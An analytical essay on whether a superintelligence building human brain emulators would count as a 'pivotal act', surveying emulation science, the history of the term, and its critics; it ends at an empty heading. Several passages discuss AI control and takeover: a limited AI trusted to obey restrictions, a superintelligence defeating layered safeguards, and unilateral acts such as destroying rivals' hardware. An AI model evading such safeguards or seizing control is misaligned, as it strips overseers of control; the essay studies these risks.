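# Brain emulation as a pivotal act by the first superintelligence, and the problem of governing it

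## The proposal and what it assumes

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a particular person's brain into software closely enough that the software behaves as that person would. Some people who worry about advanced AI have suggested developing it with the first superintelligence, meaning the first AI that far exceeds the best humans at practically all cognitive tasks. The people who build the superintelligence would have it make brain emulation work, then leave the problem of building safe AI to copies of human researchers rather than let the superintelligence decide humanity's future.

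The best-known version is a thought experiment in *Pivotal act*, an entry on Arbital, a wiki that carried much of the early writing on AI alignment (the problem of making an AI pursue what its makers intend). A later forum post, *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, dates the entry to 2015. The AI in the thought experiment can build molecular nanotechnology but is restricted from modelling human minds in any detail. Its operators order it to build "a device for scanning human brains and running them at high speed". It does this without simulating whole human brains as test cases, and fifty emulated researchers then run at 10,000 times normal speed.

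### The sequence

The full plan has five steps:

1. A developer builds the first superintelligence, ahead of everyone else.
2. The developer trusts it with one bounded job, and with nothing open-ended.
3. The job is to make human brain emulation work, including the instruments, the neuroscience and the software.
4. Meanwhile, something holds back every other project that could produce a superintelligence.
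5. The emulated researchers solve alignment, and only then does anyone build an AI with a wider remit.

Steps 1 to 3 require the developer to have solved enough of alignment to trust the AI with nanotechnology and brain scanners, but not all of it, since a full solution would make emulated researchers unnecessary. The plan depends on the claim that a narrow job is much easier to make safe than an open-ended one.

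A limited task AI is a very capable AI that carries out one bounded task at a time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called such a system a genie, in contrast to a "sovereign", which pursues long-term goals on its own. *Task AGI* defines each order as one that can be completed with a bounded amount of effort and resources. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, gives the example of an AI that can paint all cars pink without filling the reachable universe with pink cars. *Task goal* excludes "make as many paperclips as possible" because more effort always yields more paperclips. The same entry describes a subtler failure from Disney's sorcerer's apprentice, in which filling one cauldron sounds like a bounded job, but the enchanted broomstick keeps pouring until the workshop floods.

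Getting emulation to work looks more like painting the cars than making paperclips. But the order in Arbital's thought experiment also specifies "minimum simulation error", which has no natural stopping point, since an AI could always spend more effort reducing the error. A real order would need to set a tolerance instead. Operators could also answer the AI's questions before and during the job, which *Task AGI* counts among the reasons to expect a task AI to be safer, but this only helps where the AI notices an ambiguity.

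The restriction on modelling minds also makes the emulator harder to debug. An engineer would normally run brains on it and look at what goes wrong. The AI in the thought experiment has to emulate human brains correctly without doing that, and Arbital stipulates that it can.

Arbital's version has no step 4 and relies on speed instead. At 10,000 times human speed, the emulations do ten years of thinking in just under nine hours, so rival projects have no time to catch up. If they ran at ordinary human speed, somebody would have to stop every rival from finishing first during those ten years. The slower the emulations run, the longer a moratorium (an enforced halt to the development of more capable AI) has to last.

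Arbital concedes that the researchers might fail at step 5. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 forum dialogue about a crash programme for emulation, gives the clearest case for relying on them anyway. Most plans for surviving advanced AI try either to slow AI down or to make alignment research more productive. Emulation would instead run the same researchers faster. The dialogue adds that a copy of a human might offer a better guarantee of good intentions than a language model does.

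That last point is open to dispute. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) observe in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* that humans wage war and show systematic biases, and that a straightforward replica of a human brain would reproduce its weaknesses along with its strengths. Small errors in the physical details could also make the copy behave in unintended ways. So the plan needs both well-chosen people and accurate copies of them.

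### The kinds of AI that the plan has to tell apart

The plan permits one sort of digital mind and holds back another. De novo AI, also called pure AI, is AI that is not a copy of any particular brain. The main example is the large language models behind today's chatbots, which engineers train on data.

Neuromorphic AI borrows mechanisms from the brain without copying a person. For example, an AI could learn by the same rule as the human cortex but hold nobody's memories. Mineault and colleagues discuss several ways of borrowing from the brain that might make AI safer, including trying to infer the brain's loss functions (the quantities that its learning tends to reduce) and build them into AI systems.

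Emulation research could also produce unwanted neuromorphic AI. One of Arbital's examples of existential catastrophe is a detailed scan of a human brain that reveals how the cortex and cerebellum compute, and so quickly leads to neuromorphic AI with the wrong values. The knowledge that step 3 must generate could therefore make step 4 fail.

### What it takes to copy a brain

An emulation matches a system's outputs by reproducing the internal causes that produced them, down to some chosen level of biological detail, while a simulation only has to match the outputs. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), the most thorough recent survey of the field, uses this distinction, which Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008.

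Their illustration is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the author's style, but if a user asks about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the answer will most likely be made up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. This matters for step 2, because a carelessly worded order for fifty working researchers could produce convincing imitations of them instead.

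djbinder (2026), in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a long forum memo, divides the technical problem into two parts. Scanning reads out the state of one particular brain: which neurons connect to which, through what kinds of synapse (the junctions between neurons), and how strongly. The complete wiring diagram is the connectome. Functionalization means working out the rules by which neurons compute and change. In terms of an artificial neural network, a scan supplies the weights, and functionalization supplies the program that runs them and the rule that updates them. Either part is useless without the other.

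The roundworm *C. elegans* is the standard example of a scan without the rules. Biologists published the wiring diagram of its about 300 neurons in 1986, but forty years later nobody has a faithful emulation of the worm. Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on the problem, concludes in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that a wiring diagram alone does not hold enough information to simulate a brain. In one experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers used light to switch on individual neurons in the worm's head and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict, because the worm's neurons also communicate chemically outside their synapses.

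A simulation at Fudan University in China shows the opposite failure, because it has as many neurons as a human brain but doesn't copy any particular person's brain. Max Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 survey, describes it in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. In 2024 the Fudan team simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of natural speed, for about five minutes of biological time. No synapse-level scan of a human brain exists, so the team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show a single cell. They also cut the number of synapses per neuron to an average of 600, between a fifth and a tenth of the real figure.

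Functionalization is harder over longer timescales. Biologists understand fairly well how a neuron responds to its inputs over milliseconds. Over minutes and hours, synapses grow stronger or weaker, and over days and weeks they form and disappear. Learning and long-term memory depend on these slower changes, which are hard to study because the methods that can resolve individual synapses also destroy the tissue, so they capture only a single moment.

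According to djbinder, most demonstrations to date leave out the slow changes and hold the connection strengths fixed. Such an emulation of a human might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form new memories. That would be good enough for some neuroscience, but this proposal would not work, because alignment researchers need to remember what they worked out on previous days.

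Slightly wrong rules would cause a subtler problem. djbinder expects them to act something like long-term drug use, leaving a recognisable person with altered learning, emotions and personality. The evidence is indirect, drawn from the effects of antidepressants, sedatives, gene variants and sleep loss on living people, and no one has an emulation to test.

### Where the science stands in late 2026

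Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) was the first detailed study of feasibility. According to the wiki entry *Whole Brain Emulation*, they concluded that human emulation would be possible before mid-century if technological trends continued and funding was sufficient. Zanichelli and colleagues use the roadmap as their baseline. Since 2008, the effective data rate of neural recording has risen about a hundredfold. The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

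The fruit fly is the largest adult animal with a finished map of its neural connections. Proofread connectomes exist for a female's brain, with roughly 140,000 neurons, and a male's whole central nervous system, with about 166,000. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley built a working model from the female map. Each digital neuron computes its firing rate from its inputs, the strength of each connection and whether that connection excites or inhibits. The researchers fed sugar signals into the model's taste neurons and simulated how the activity spread. Schons reports that the resulting patterns matched recordings from real flies "to a reasonable degree", and that the model reproduced a single act of feeding and grooming.

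In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body. Futurism reports that the body is NeuroMechFly v2, a physics simulation of a fly from the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, which sends sensory signals to the model and receives motor commands from it. In Eon's video the fly stretches its legs, rubs its front feet together and drinks from a bowl. The claim that this is the first embodied whole-brain emulation to produce several behaviours is Eon's own. Philip Shiu, the senior scientist behind the 2024 model, works at Eon and is a co-author of the 2025 survey.

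The demonstration makes progress by connecting a brain-wide map to movement, but Eon's fly has no learning or memory, and nothing that happens to it changes its wiring. Living male flies remember being rejected in courtship, and flies that have fought remember how the fight went. Schons lists wiring that changes with activity among the things an emulation must include, and he finds no existing model with everything on the list. The lack of learning is a difference of kind that remains unresolved in the fly, although Eon's cofounder says that after the fly, "the question for the mouse becomes one of scale, not of kind".

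No one has a mouse connectome. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the whole brain. It contains some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses that software detected and people have only begun to check. Eon's *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence*, a marketing page, claims a scan of 1.81 cubic millimetres, which would still be under 0.4% of the brain. The largest human reconstruction is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and annotators have fully proofread 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

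Mapping a brain faces no known physical barrier, since fixed tissue can be imaged for as long as necessary, but recording its activity is harder. Zanichelli and colleagues find that no one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once at single-neuron resolution. The best results are around 80% of the brain in zebrafish larvae and half the nervous system in the worm. They expect whole-brain recording in mammals to stay out of reach for the foreseeable future, so they propose learning how structure determines function in small animals, then inferring the function of a larger brain from its scan.

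One team has recorded about 70,000 neurons in a single zebrafish larva for two hours, and the connectome of that same fish is in preparation. Comparing the two would be a good test, in a vertebrate, of how much of the recorded activity researchers could have predicted from the connectome.

The survey does not cover personality preservation or consciousness. That is reasonable for a technical review, but the proposal depends on personality preservation because it requires particular researchers with their judgement and values intact. Human emulation of any sort is probably decades away at the present pace, which is why the plan relies on a superintelligence to achieve it.

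Even if the AI could make emulation possible, two questions remain. The first is whether doing so would count as a pivotal act, in the narrow sense of an action that ensures a good outcome from advanced AI or makes one far more likely. The second is whether anyone could govern the resulting world, where other AI would be banned, emulation would be legal, and a small group of copied people would be working on what comes next.

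## What counts as a pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who coined the term "pivotal act", reserved it for "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". This definition appears in the Arbital entry that contains the uploading thought experiment, now hosted on the forum LessWrong. A later formulation is easier to apply. It defines pivotal acts as events that overturn the current strategic situation, "events that decisively settle a win, or drastically increase the probability of a win".

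The billion-year horizon excludes acts that bring large benefits today but leave the long-run future as uncertain as before, such as curing cancer, proving the Riemann hypothesis or making a billion dollars on the stock market. Yudkowsky assumes that superintelligence will settle what happens for a very long time. If somebody builds an AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips, for example, nobody can correct the mistake later. On that assumption, an act matters in a billion years mainly by changing which superintelligences people build or who can build them. A "win" is a future that achieves most of the value it could have achieved.

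Few candidates qualify as pivotal acts. One is human intelligence enhancement so powerful that the best enhanced people are qualitatively smarter than anyone alive today. Another is a limited task AI that prevents all hostile superintelligences from arising, perhaps only for a while and with acceptable collateral damage. Nanotechnology counts if it gives its operators a direct route to one of the other pivotal acts. Yudkowsky calls two further cases borderline: a widely used gene therapy that raises everyone to an IQ of at least 120, and a unified world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies.

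### Why the term is guarded

Yudkowsky expected people to stretch the term, so he marked it as "guarded". Another entry, *Guarded definition*, explains the practice through an invented researcher, Alice, who studies supermarket shoppers. She argues that people are natural objects, so their choice of groceries is natural selection, and a programme in evolutionary biology ought to fund her. Bob and his colleagues then adopt a narrower term, "ecologically natural selection", for things like birds breeding in the wild. If Alice claims that the new term also covers supermarkets, she breaks a norm of the discussion, because Bob's group created it to exclude her example.

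The abuse that worried Yudkowsky also involves grant money. Suppose a funder who fears that advanced AI will wipe out humanity offers grants for "AI safety". Applicants will be tempted to propose papers they know they can finish, such as one on robotic cars putting truckers out of work, or one on legal liability when a factory machine crushes a worker. These harms are real, but they are much easier problems than making an AI safe when it is smarter than its makers. An applicant who has to defend the choice can always argue that unemployment slows growth, that slower growth makes countries more hostile to each other, and that hostile countries find it harder to avoid an AI arms race.

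Each link in that chain might hold, and the paper might have some effect on humanity's survival, but that is a very weak standard. Yudkowsky calls this a bait and switch, in which talk of human extinction attracts the funder and the money then goes to work with little bearing on that risk. The funder pays for research that universities would have done anyway.

*Strained argument*, a companion entry from December 2015, describes how such reasoning looks to an observer. Alice sees a man cutting a bicycle lock with a hacksaw. Bob suggests that the man owns the bike and lost the key, which is unlikely but possible. When Alice proposes to photograph the man, Bob adds that the man might run away because he has a phobia of cameras. By then Bob is defending a conclusion instead of looking for the most likely explanation.

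One LessWrong reader objected to protecting a word this way and gave up on the entry early, arguing that rudeness depends on wide social agreement and that nobody can create it by declaration. The reader also suspected that the "AI alignment researchers" whose usage the entry describes were about half a dozen people in one office. The complaint about etiquette is fair and helps explain why the attempt to protect the word failed, but it doesn't affect the case for having a word for the narrow idea.

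### The large pool and the deck of cards

Yudkowsky offers two ways to tell a pivotal act from something merely useful. One is to ask whether the act is just one of many inputs into a large pool. His main example is an AI confined so tightly that it can only prove theorems. Its operators choose the theorems in advance, all of them in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard foundation for mathematics. A machine checks each proof and then discards it, so the operators learn only that the theorem has a proof.

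Such an oracle might be very safe, and it would advance mathematics, which helps alignment research. But many other things also advance mathematics, and the oracle would probably add little to the total. AI companies would go on competing, alignment would remain unsolved, and the world would still be in danger. Yudkowsky says that if someone found a clever use for the oracle that led directly to a good outcome, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works, would make it a research priority. The verdict on a device depends on the whole route from the device to the outcome, so better ideas about how to use it can change that verdict.

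The second test compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards. Most of the cards are ordinary AI systems, such as chess programs and voice assistants. A few are aces, which stand for superintelligences, red for good ones and black for disastrous ones. Dealing continues until an ace appears or some other card stops the game. Companies may well build voice assistants because consumers want them, as some people say, but a voice assistant doesn't stop the game, so an ace could still be dealt later.

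Suppose a red ace stands for superintelligence that turns out well and a black ace for superintelligence that turns out badly. A card that changes the aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal, even though either colour could still turn up. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal, and a card that makes the dealer 1% slower isn't pivotal either. A joker that permanently keeps every ace from appearing would matter on a scale of a billion years, but Yudkowsky declines to call it good because it removes the red aces along with the black ones. A permanent ban on superintelligence therefore does not automatically count as a pivotal act.

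### The test as a difference in probability

The card examples compare the chance of a good outcome with the act and without it:

Δ = P(good outcome, given the act) − P(good outcome, without the act)

Δ is 80 percentage points for the first card and one for the second. Yudkowsky doesn't write the formula out. He doubts that people can put solid numbers on the effect of each intervention, and remarks that if they could, nobody would need a category like "pivotal".

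The examples place the threshold for Δ somewhere between one and eighty percentage points. They also leave unclear whether "drastically" refers to the difference between the two chances of survival or to their ratio. An act that raises the chance from 1% to 10% adds only nine percentage points but makes survival ten times as likely.

The starting probability also limits how much an act can improve the odds. If someone believes that things will go well with 90% probability, no act can add more than ten percentage points, so hardly anything could be pivotal for that person, whereas someone who puts the chance near zero has room for an improvement of almost 100 points. Yudkowsky is in the second group. In *AGI Ruin*, his June 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, he writes that he would accept a powerful AI that performed a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion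 people. Two people can therefore agree on what an act would do and still disagree about whether it is pivotal, because they expect different outcomes without it.

Estimating Δ requires a forecast of what would happen without the act. Suppose an act would bring the chance of a good outcome to 70%. If the alternative is an unrestrained race with a 10% chance, Δ is 60 points. If governments would otherwise have agreed on a treaty that gave a 60% chance, Δ is 10 points. Δ is also smaller if another developer would have done the same thing six months later. For uploading, Yudkowsky's default assumes that the same researchers would work at the same speed as everyone else in an arms race, and that nobody else would produce any uploads. Both assumptions make Δ larger.

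In the entry, Yudkowsky also calls a pivotal act a hinge, meaning that the best strategy changes drastically after it. A hinge usually comes with a large Δ, but it doesn't have to. For example, if a race between companies became a race between two governments with the same odds of disaster, everyone would need a new strategy, but Δ would be zero.

### The change of November 2021

Under the original definition, both disasters and successes could be pivotal. An event qualified if it settled a win or a loss, drastically changed the probability of either, or changed the future conditions that would decide between them. The first item on the old list of pivotal events was an AI with the wrong values taking over the universe.

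This made ordinary questions confusing. Someone who asks how hard pivotal acts tend to be normally wants to know how hard it is to save the world, but the term also covered destroying it, which looks far easier. Yudkowsky had suggested "pivotal achievement" for the good cases, but few people used it. On 16 November 2021, one day after LessWrong published a long debate on alignment between Yudkowsky and the researcher Richard Ngo, another contributor rewrote the entry with Yudkowsky's agreement. "Pivotal act" now meant only good events, "existential catastrophe" covered the bad ones, and "astronomically significant event" covered both. Readers of older texts therefore need to check which meaning the author had in mind. For instance, the detailed brain scan that leads to dangerous neuromorphic AI was a "pivotal event" under the old definition but is an "existential catastrophe" under the new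 one.

The rewrite also dropped the clause about changing the conditions that decide between winning and losing, so the summary definition now mentions only settling a win or making one much more likely. The discussion of uploading still relies on the older idea, since it describes the uploads as changing "the major determinants of winning". Applying the new wording strictly would also require knowing how much the uploads raise the probability of a win.

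One participant in the discussion had been considering a nuclear attack on every chip factory on Earth as a possible pivotal act, and complained that the new wording made it borderline. He added that every outcome both pivotal and good now seemed to depend on solving alignment. His point holds for the AI-based items on the list, since each requires an AI that people can trust with a dangerous task. But the list also includes human intelligence enhancement, which could begin without any advanced AI.

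### Ending the race with rivals

The term's meaning kept drifting after the new wording. In June 2022, Raemon argued for the strict sense in a LessWrong post, *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*. He had only started hearing the term in 2020, and it spread quickly after MIRI released its 2021 conversations. He thought most people had picked it up from context without reading the definition. In particular, he saw them using it for anything that delays advanced AI by a few years or decades.

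A delay by itself gives humanity more time but does not remove the danger. One commenter replied that a delay can be pivotal if it comes with a way to use the time. Suppose another plan is sure to succeed if humanity survives for six years after the first human-level AI. Then a six-year delay is enough. Without such a plan, the delay has to last as long as the problem takes to solve. The commenter preferred open-ended delays because predictions that a team will do something very novel within a fixed number of years are often wrong.

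Yudkowsky's own writing also encouraged people to use "pivotal act" for whatever removes the pressure from rival AI projects. In *AGI Ruin* he describes it as a large task that prevents other people from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is to "burn all GPUs", the graphics processors developers use to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, but chose it because it would take a slightly more powerful AI than stopping everyone else actually requires, and because he can disown it when people object.

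For Yudkowsky the two meanings rarely conflict. He thinks that if the leading developer holds back, somebody else will destroy the world within months or a few years, so stopping the others would do the most to raise the chance of a good outcome. Someone who first read the term in that essay would have little reason to suspect that the written definition was different.

Thomas Cederborg showed in 2024 that performing a pivotal act is different from buying ample time. He described a limited AI that shuts down all competing projects and ensures that its designers succeed in giving a later, more powerful AI whatever goal they choose (the alignment target). His original title was "A Pivotal Act AI might not buy a lot of time". One reader objected that an act that doesn't buy ample time isn't pivotal. Another replied, citing the uploading example, that the definition requires a drastically better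 chance of winning, which an act can provide without guaranteeing ample time.

Cederborg accepted the second reader's point but changed the title because calling the AI's launch a pivotal act implied that the launch was good. LessWrong's index of posts, *Pivotal Acts*, now lists the piece under a title about shutting down competing projects. In his scenario, the designers no longer have to worry about rivals or about missing their target. They could therefore succeed in building an AI with a badly chosen goal, and Cederborg thinks some such goals would lead to a future worse than extinction. Ending the race might then do more harm than good, in which case it would not count as a pivotal act under the strict definition. The case also shows a problem with the probability formula, which treats all bad outcomes as equally bad. If some outcomes are worse than extinction, the comparison has to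 weigh how bad each one is.

Cederborg constructed another scenario for the opposite case, a pivotal act that gains almost no time. Without the act, some AI would almost certainly have killed everyone. A man named Dave, with authority from the UN Security Council, launches an AI that permanently ends all unauthorised projects and also rules out anything worse than extinction. But pressures unrelated to rivals, which he calls internal time pressure, still force people to launch a far more powerful AI soon afterwards. An electorate has to choose this second AI's goal from several proposals, one of which has a flaw no one has noticed. If that proposal wins, people live long and pleasant lives while humanity gradually dies out over a few dozen generations. Dave's launch greatly improves humanity's chances but leaves very little time to find the flaw.

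An act can end competition without being pivotal, and a pivotal act can still leave people in a hurry. If a plan depends on careful research after the act, knowing that the rivals have stopped isn't enough.

### Acting alone and by force

Many people use "pivotal act" to mean a drastic step that one group takes on its own with the help of powerful AI. *What are "pivotal acts"?*, an explainer by the education project AISafety.info, gives this as the typical meaning, with the example of an AI that systematically destroys important computing hardware. The explainer contrasts this with Yudkowsky's meaning, but adds that in typical use a human attack on a single AI lab might count, which would mean a pivotal act doesn't have to involve the help of AI.

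According to the explainer, Yudkowsky has stressed that he meant an act involving powerful AI. That fits his aim of finding a task that would make a limited AI worth building. An AI that is harmless because it can do nothing important is easy to make, and his example is a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. But the list in Arbital's entry includes enhancing human intelligence without mentioning AI, so the written definition is broader than his stated intention.

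The definition also does not mention force. Better brains would not require anyone to attack a competitor, and the uploading example physically interferes with nobody. In *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are* (2023), Johannes Mayer complains that many people equate the term with using advanced AI to take over the world. He uses the example of omniscient machine-learning researchers to show that an act can be pivotal without any central controller. The confusion is understandable, because the best-known example is destroying other people's hardware. Whether anyone should plan such an act is a separate question.

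### Objections to the concept

In reply to Raemon's plea, one reader argued that people should drop the term altogether. The reader said that it draws an artificial line through a continuous range of actions and nudges people towards heroic deeds, which are mostly not how people make complex systems safe. The reader borrowed the phrase "wrong-way reduction" from the writer David Chapman, who uses it for replacing a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder to solve. In this case, the messy problem of reducing the risk from AI is replaced with the tidy one of finding a single act that saves the world, which may be harder.

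The reader compares the situation to a nuclear power plant. An armed team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting the reactor down safely. But engineers make plants safe mostly through many layers of protection, each of which stops some failures from spreading.

The definition could overlook safeguards that are decisive only in combination. Suppose that catastrophe is certain without safeguards, and that each of twenty independent safeguards prevents a fifth of the disasters that reach it. All twenty together cut the risk to about 1.2%, and removing any one raises it only to about 1.4%. No safeguard is close to pivotal when the other nineteen are in place, even though together they make survival probable. Each would fail the large-pool test, so a funder who applied the test to each safeguard separately would finance none of them.

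The example depends on the safeguards failing independently. Unlike a reactor, a superintelligence could try to get past its safeguards. It might find one weakness common to all twenty, or defeat them one after another, and then the last few layers would add very little.

A defender of the concept answered that advanced AI will destroy the world by default and that no smooth process leads from the present to a good future. The critic had challenged people to name any pivotal act in the past three billion years. The defender replied that advanced AI is a new kind of event, so the rarity of past decisive acts doesn't show whether one is needed now. The defender also answered the charge that the tidy problem is harder, arguing that concrete plans only make the difficulty visible, while vague ones let people feel more hopeful than they should.

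The critic replied that most safety comes from sources other than heroism, but denied having said that heroism never works. For example, as AI grows more powerful, developers may find that well-aligned systems perform and sell better, which would give them a commercial reason to work on part of the problem. The critic conceded that this incentive might not be enough by itself, but thought that such forces could become strong enough without any single event that people would recognise as decisive at the time.

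In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Andrew Critch, who opposes plans for pivotal acts, defines a pivotal act as a single, world-changing act that moves humanity from a dangerous path to a safer one. He suggests looking instead for a series of acts by many people and institutions that would have the same result. This would take more coordination, but he expects it to be more feasible and to involve less extreme risks. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy accepts a process if it turns out to be the most likely to succeed, but objects to ruling out single acts before the search begins. The written definition doesn't settle this, because it specifies the size of the effect but not how many people or steps may produce it. A long campaign by many institutions could qualify if judged as a whole.

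Raemon himself was unsure how useful the concept is. He thought it captured one important requirement, that a plan must at some point bring humanity out of the period of acute danger. He had seen many plans that sounded helpful but would not do this even in combination. He suggested that people who reject the all-or-nothing framing stop using the term rather than change its meaning.

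## Whether enabling emulation meets the definition

Arbital's list of potential pivotal acts includes a limited task AI that uploads people into software and runs them at speeds closer to an AI's. The same entry's list of existential catastrophes includes a detailed brain scan that leads to unsafe neuromorphic AI. Work on brain emulation can therefore lead to a pivotal act or contribute to an existential catastrophe, depending partly on whether the researchers finish before someone else uses the scan results to build unsafe neuromorphic AI.

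The listed act is also narrower than making emulation possible. In the thought experiment, the turning point comes when the operators upload fifty researchers and run them at high speed. An unused scanner does not change the odds. A working emulator could still qualify the way nanotechnology does, as a direct route to another act on the list, but only if its owners have the volunteers, the computers and enough of a lead to go straight on to the research.

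### The argument in five premises

Arbital's case for calling the example pivotal takes only a few sentences. It depends on five premises:

1. A developer can have an AI build working emulators safely without trusting that AI in general.
2. Without this AI, there would be no emulations in time to matter.
3. The emulated researchers gain far more unhurried time than anyone else has.
4. That time greatly raises the chance of solving alignment.
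5. No rival builds a superintelligence before they finish.

Whether enabling emulation is a pivotal act depends on how much the odds of a good outcome improve once the emulated researchers are running. The risk of having an AI build the emulator affects whether the attempt is wise, not whether the act is pivotal. Suppose that running the emulations would raise the chance of a good outcome from 10% to 70%, but the AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone while it builds the emulator. Successful uploading would add 60 percentage points, but attempting it would add only 25, because the attempt gives a 35% chance of a good outcome. Someone could agree that uploading is pivotal and still refuse to try it with a more dangerous AI.

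Arbital's entry says that the extra time uploaded researchers would have could plausibly, by itself, make the difference between an AI that achieves nearly all possible value and one that achieves almost none. It compares what uploading them might achieve to a card that changes the aces from 10% red to 90% red.

### Whether the job is narrow enough to be safe

The restriction on modelling human minds is meant to make the AI safer, since an AI that understands people poorly is less able to manipulate them. But Arbital also warns that most interesting tasks require general cognitive abilities, and building a brain emulator looks like such a task.

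*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* ranks the parts of an emulation project by how soon AI could take them over. Tracing neurons through images comes first, because deep learning began to speed it up substantially in 2017. Modelling a nervous system from its wiring comes next, followed by cleverer microscopy and then the engineering of the microscopes. Managing the manufacturing, including failures, repairs and replacement parts, comes last. An AI that could do all of that would be close to a superintelligence able to maintain a fleet of robots without human help.

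Diagnosis is also hard. If a simulated piece of brain behaves differently from the living one, the fault could lie in the simulator, the scan or the biological recording. AI assistants could check all of these in parallel. But the fault could also be something nobody knew to measure, and finding it would take a deep understanding of the field. An AI that can find such a fault can also do many other things, so the operators have to rely on it to stay within its narrow order.

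The restriction on modelling minds has the same weakness. To build the emulator, the AI has to know how human neurons compute and change, and to run it, the AI needs a scan of a person's brain. It then has everything it needs to model that person, so the operators can no longer rely on its ignorance and have to rely on it obeying the restriction.

The AI can't try the emulator on whole human brains, but it could run smaller tests. One test could use organoids, which are tiny clumps of human neurons grown in a laboratory. Researchers can record an organoid's activity, then slice and scan it, and check whether a simulation built from the scan reproduces the recording. Another test, Anders Sandberg's "neural pretty printer", uses no tissue. It converts an artificial network whose computation is known into realistic model neurons, folds them into a three-dimensional shape and simulates a scan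 of the result. If the scanning method works, it should recover the original network from that scan.

Animal tests would come next. djbinder, in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, would want at least one complete mouse brain emulated before any human brain, and says that a cautious project might add monkeys. None of these tests would show whether a copied alignment researcher still reasons well after a month of work, because an organoid does no work that could be compared with its copy's and a mouse has no research habits to preserve. The first proper test would be the first emulation of a person. Scanning destroys the brain, so if the scan missed an important molecule, nobody could scan that brain again.

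*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how such an error might escape notice. Researchers who can't work out some of the brain's rules could use machine learning to fill the gaps, training the model until it behaves correctly. The result might be just like a human for thirty seconds and then slowly diverge as its inhuman learning rules take effect. An AI that measured its "simulation error" only over short periods would report success.

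If the AI is good enough for all this, the developer could ask it to solve alignment instead. The best reason to prefer emulation is that people could check an emulation more easily than a theory. Colleagues who have known a researcher for twenty years would notice some kinds of damage in the researcher's emulation, whereas a flawed proof from something much cleverer than its readers might convince all of them. This advantage is weakest for slow changes in judgement, which the smaller tests would also miss.

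Arbital's example assumes that the AI succeeds, which is fair because the example is meant to show what would count as pivotal. But a developer who wanted to carry out the plan would have no evidence for that assumption.

### Whether emulations would exist anyway

Arbital's assumption that nobody else would produce any uploads looks about right. djbinder thinks it very unlikely that anyone will scan a human brain before artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work), and estimates that funding specifically for emulation is in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. davidad, the researcher whose crash programme the 2023 dialogue discusses, gives the most optimistic estimate. He called it the first concrete plan he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, "given unlimited funding".

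The more serious doubt is that if the leader can order an emulator from its AI, the runner-up can do the same once its own AI reaches that level. The leader would then have the only uploads just for as long as its lead lasts. This hardly matters if uploads run at 10,000 times human speed, because a one-month lead gives the leader more than eight centuries of emulated work. It matters more at five times human speed, when the same lead gives only five months of work.

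### How the same research could cause a catastrophe

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* agrees that a true emulation would be a great help. A faithful copy of a person would be an aligned or mostly aligned general intelligence, and might have "a solid shot" at ending the immediate danger from AI. The paper objects to what researchers would produce before they achieved a true emulation.

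The essay calls these products partial brain emulations, meaning anything that embodies some of what makes human brains powerful, even if it can't speak or think. An accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron could count. The essay predicts that a project will produce many of these before it can emulate a whole person, because some parts of the brain are much harder to reach than others. AI companies would then use them, since their business is finding uses for pieces of intelligence. On this view, solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem makes the world more dangerous, and only solving nearly all of it helps. Arbital's brain-scan catastrophe is an extreme case of this danger.

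A project might try to avoid this by copying the brain without understanding it. In principle, it could record the position of every atom in a brain and simulate the atoms. The author gives two reasons why this wouldn't help. First, a real project would need shortcuts, such as models of neurons and small trial emulations, and each shortcut requires some understanding. Second, anyone who can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex, and could probably have done so long before.

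A commenter on the LessWrong post *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* draws a comparison with computer chips. Even the fastest modern computer can't run Pong, the 1972 video game, in real time by simulating the individual transistors of the original machine. To get useful speed, engineers have to understand the logic that the parts carry out.

The same commenter defends research to map the brain's wiring. In the commenter's view, the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm, and small laboratories have already measured most of what a full wiring diagram would add about it. Human innate drives, such as compassion, come from thousands of odd little groups of neurons elsewhere, and researchers now study about ten of these groups a year. A complete map would help them choose which groups to study, and might help them learn how to give an AI decent motives. But the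 commenter agrees with the essay about projects that aim at a true human emulation, as the one considered here does.

A superintelligence would avoid some of the danger. According to the essay, a large human project probably could not keep its discoveries secret for the many years it would need. An AI could do the research internally and hand over a finished machine, with no papers and no staff who might leave for a competitor. But the emulator's software would have to contain the rules by which neurons compute and learn, so anyone who stole it would have those rules. And once rivals heard that emulation worked, they would know that the brain's algorithms were worth pursuing.

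### What the extra time is worth

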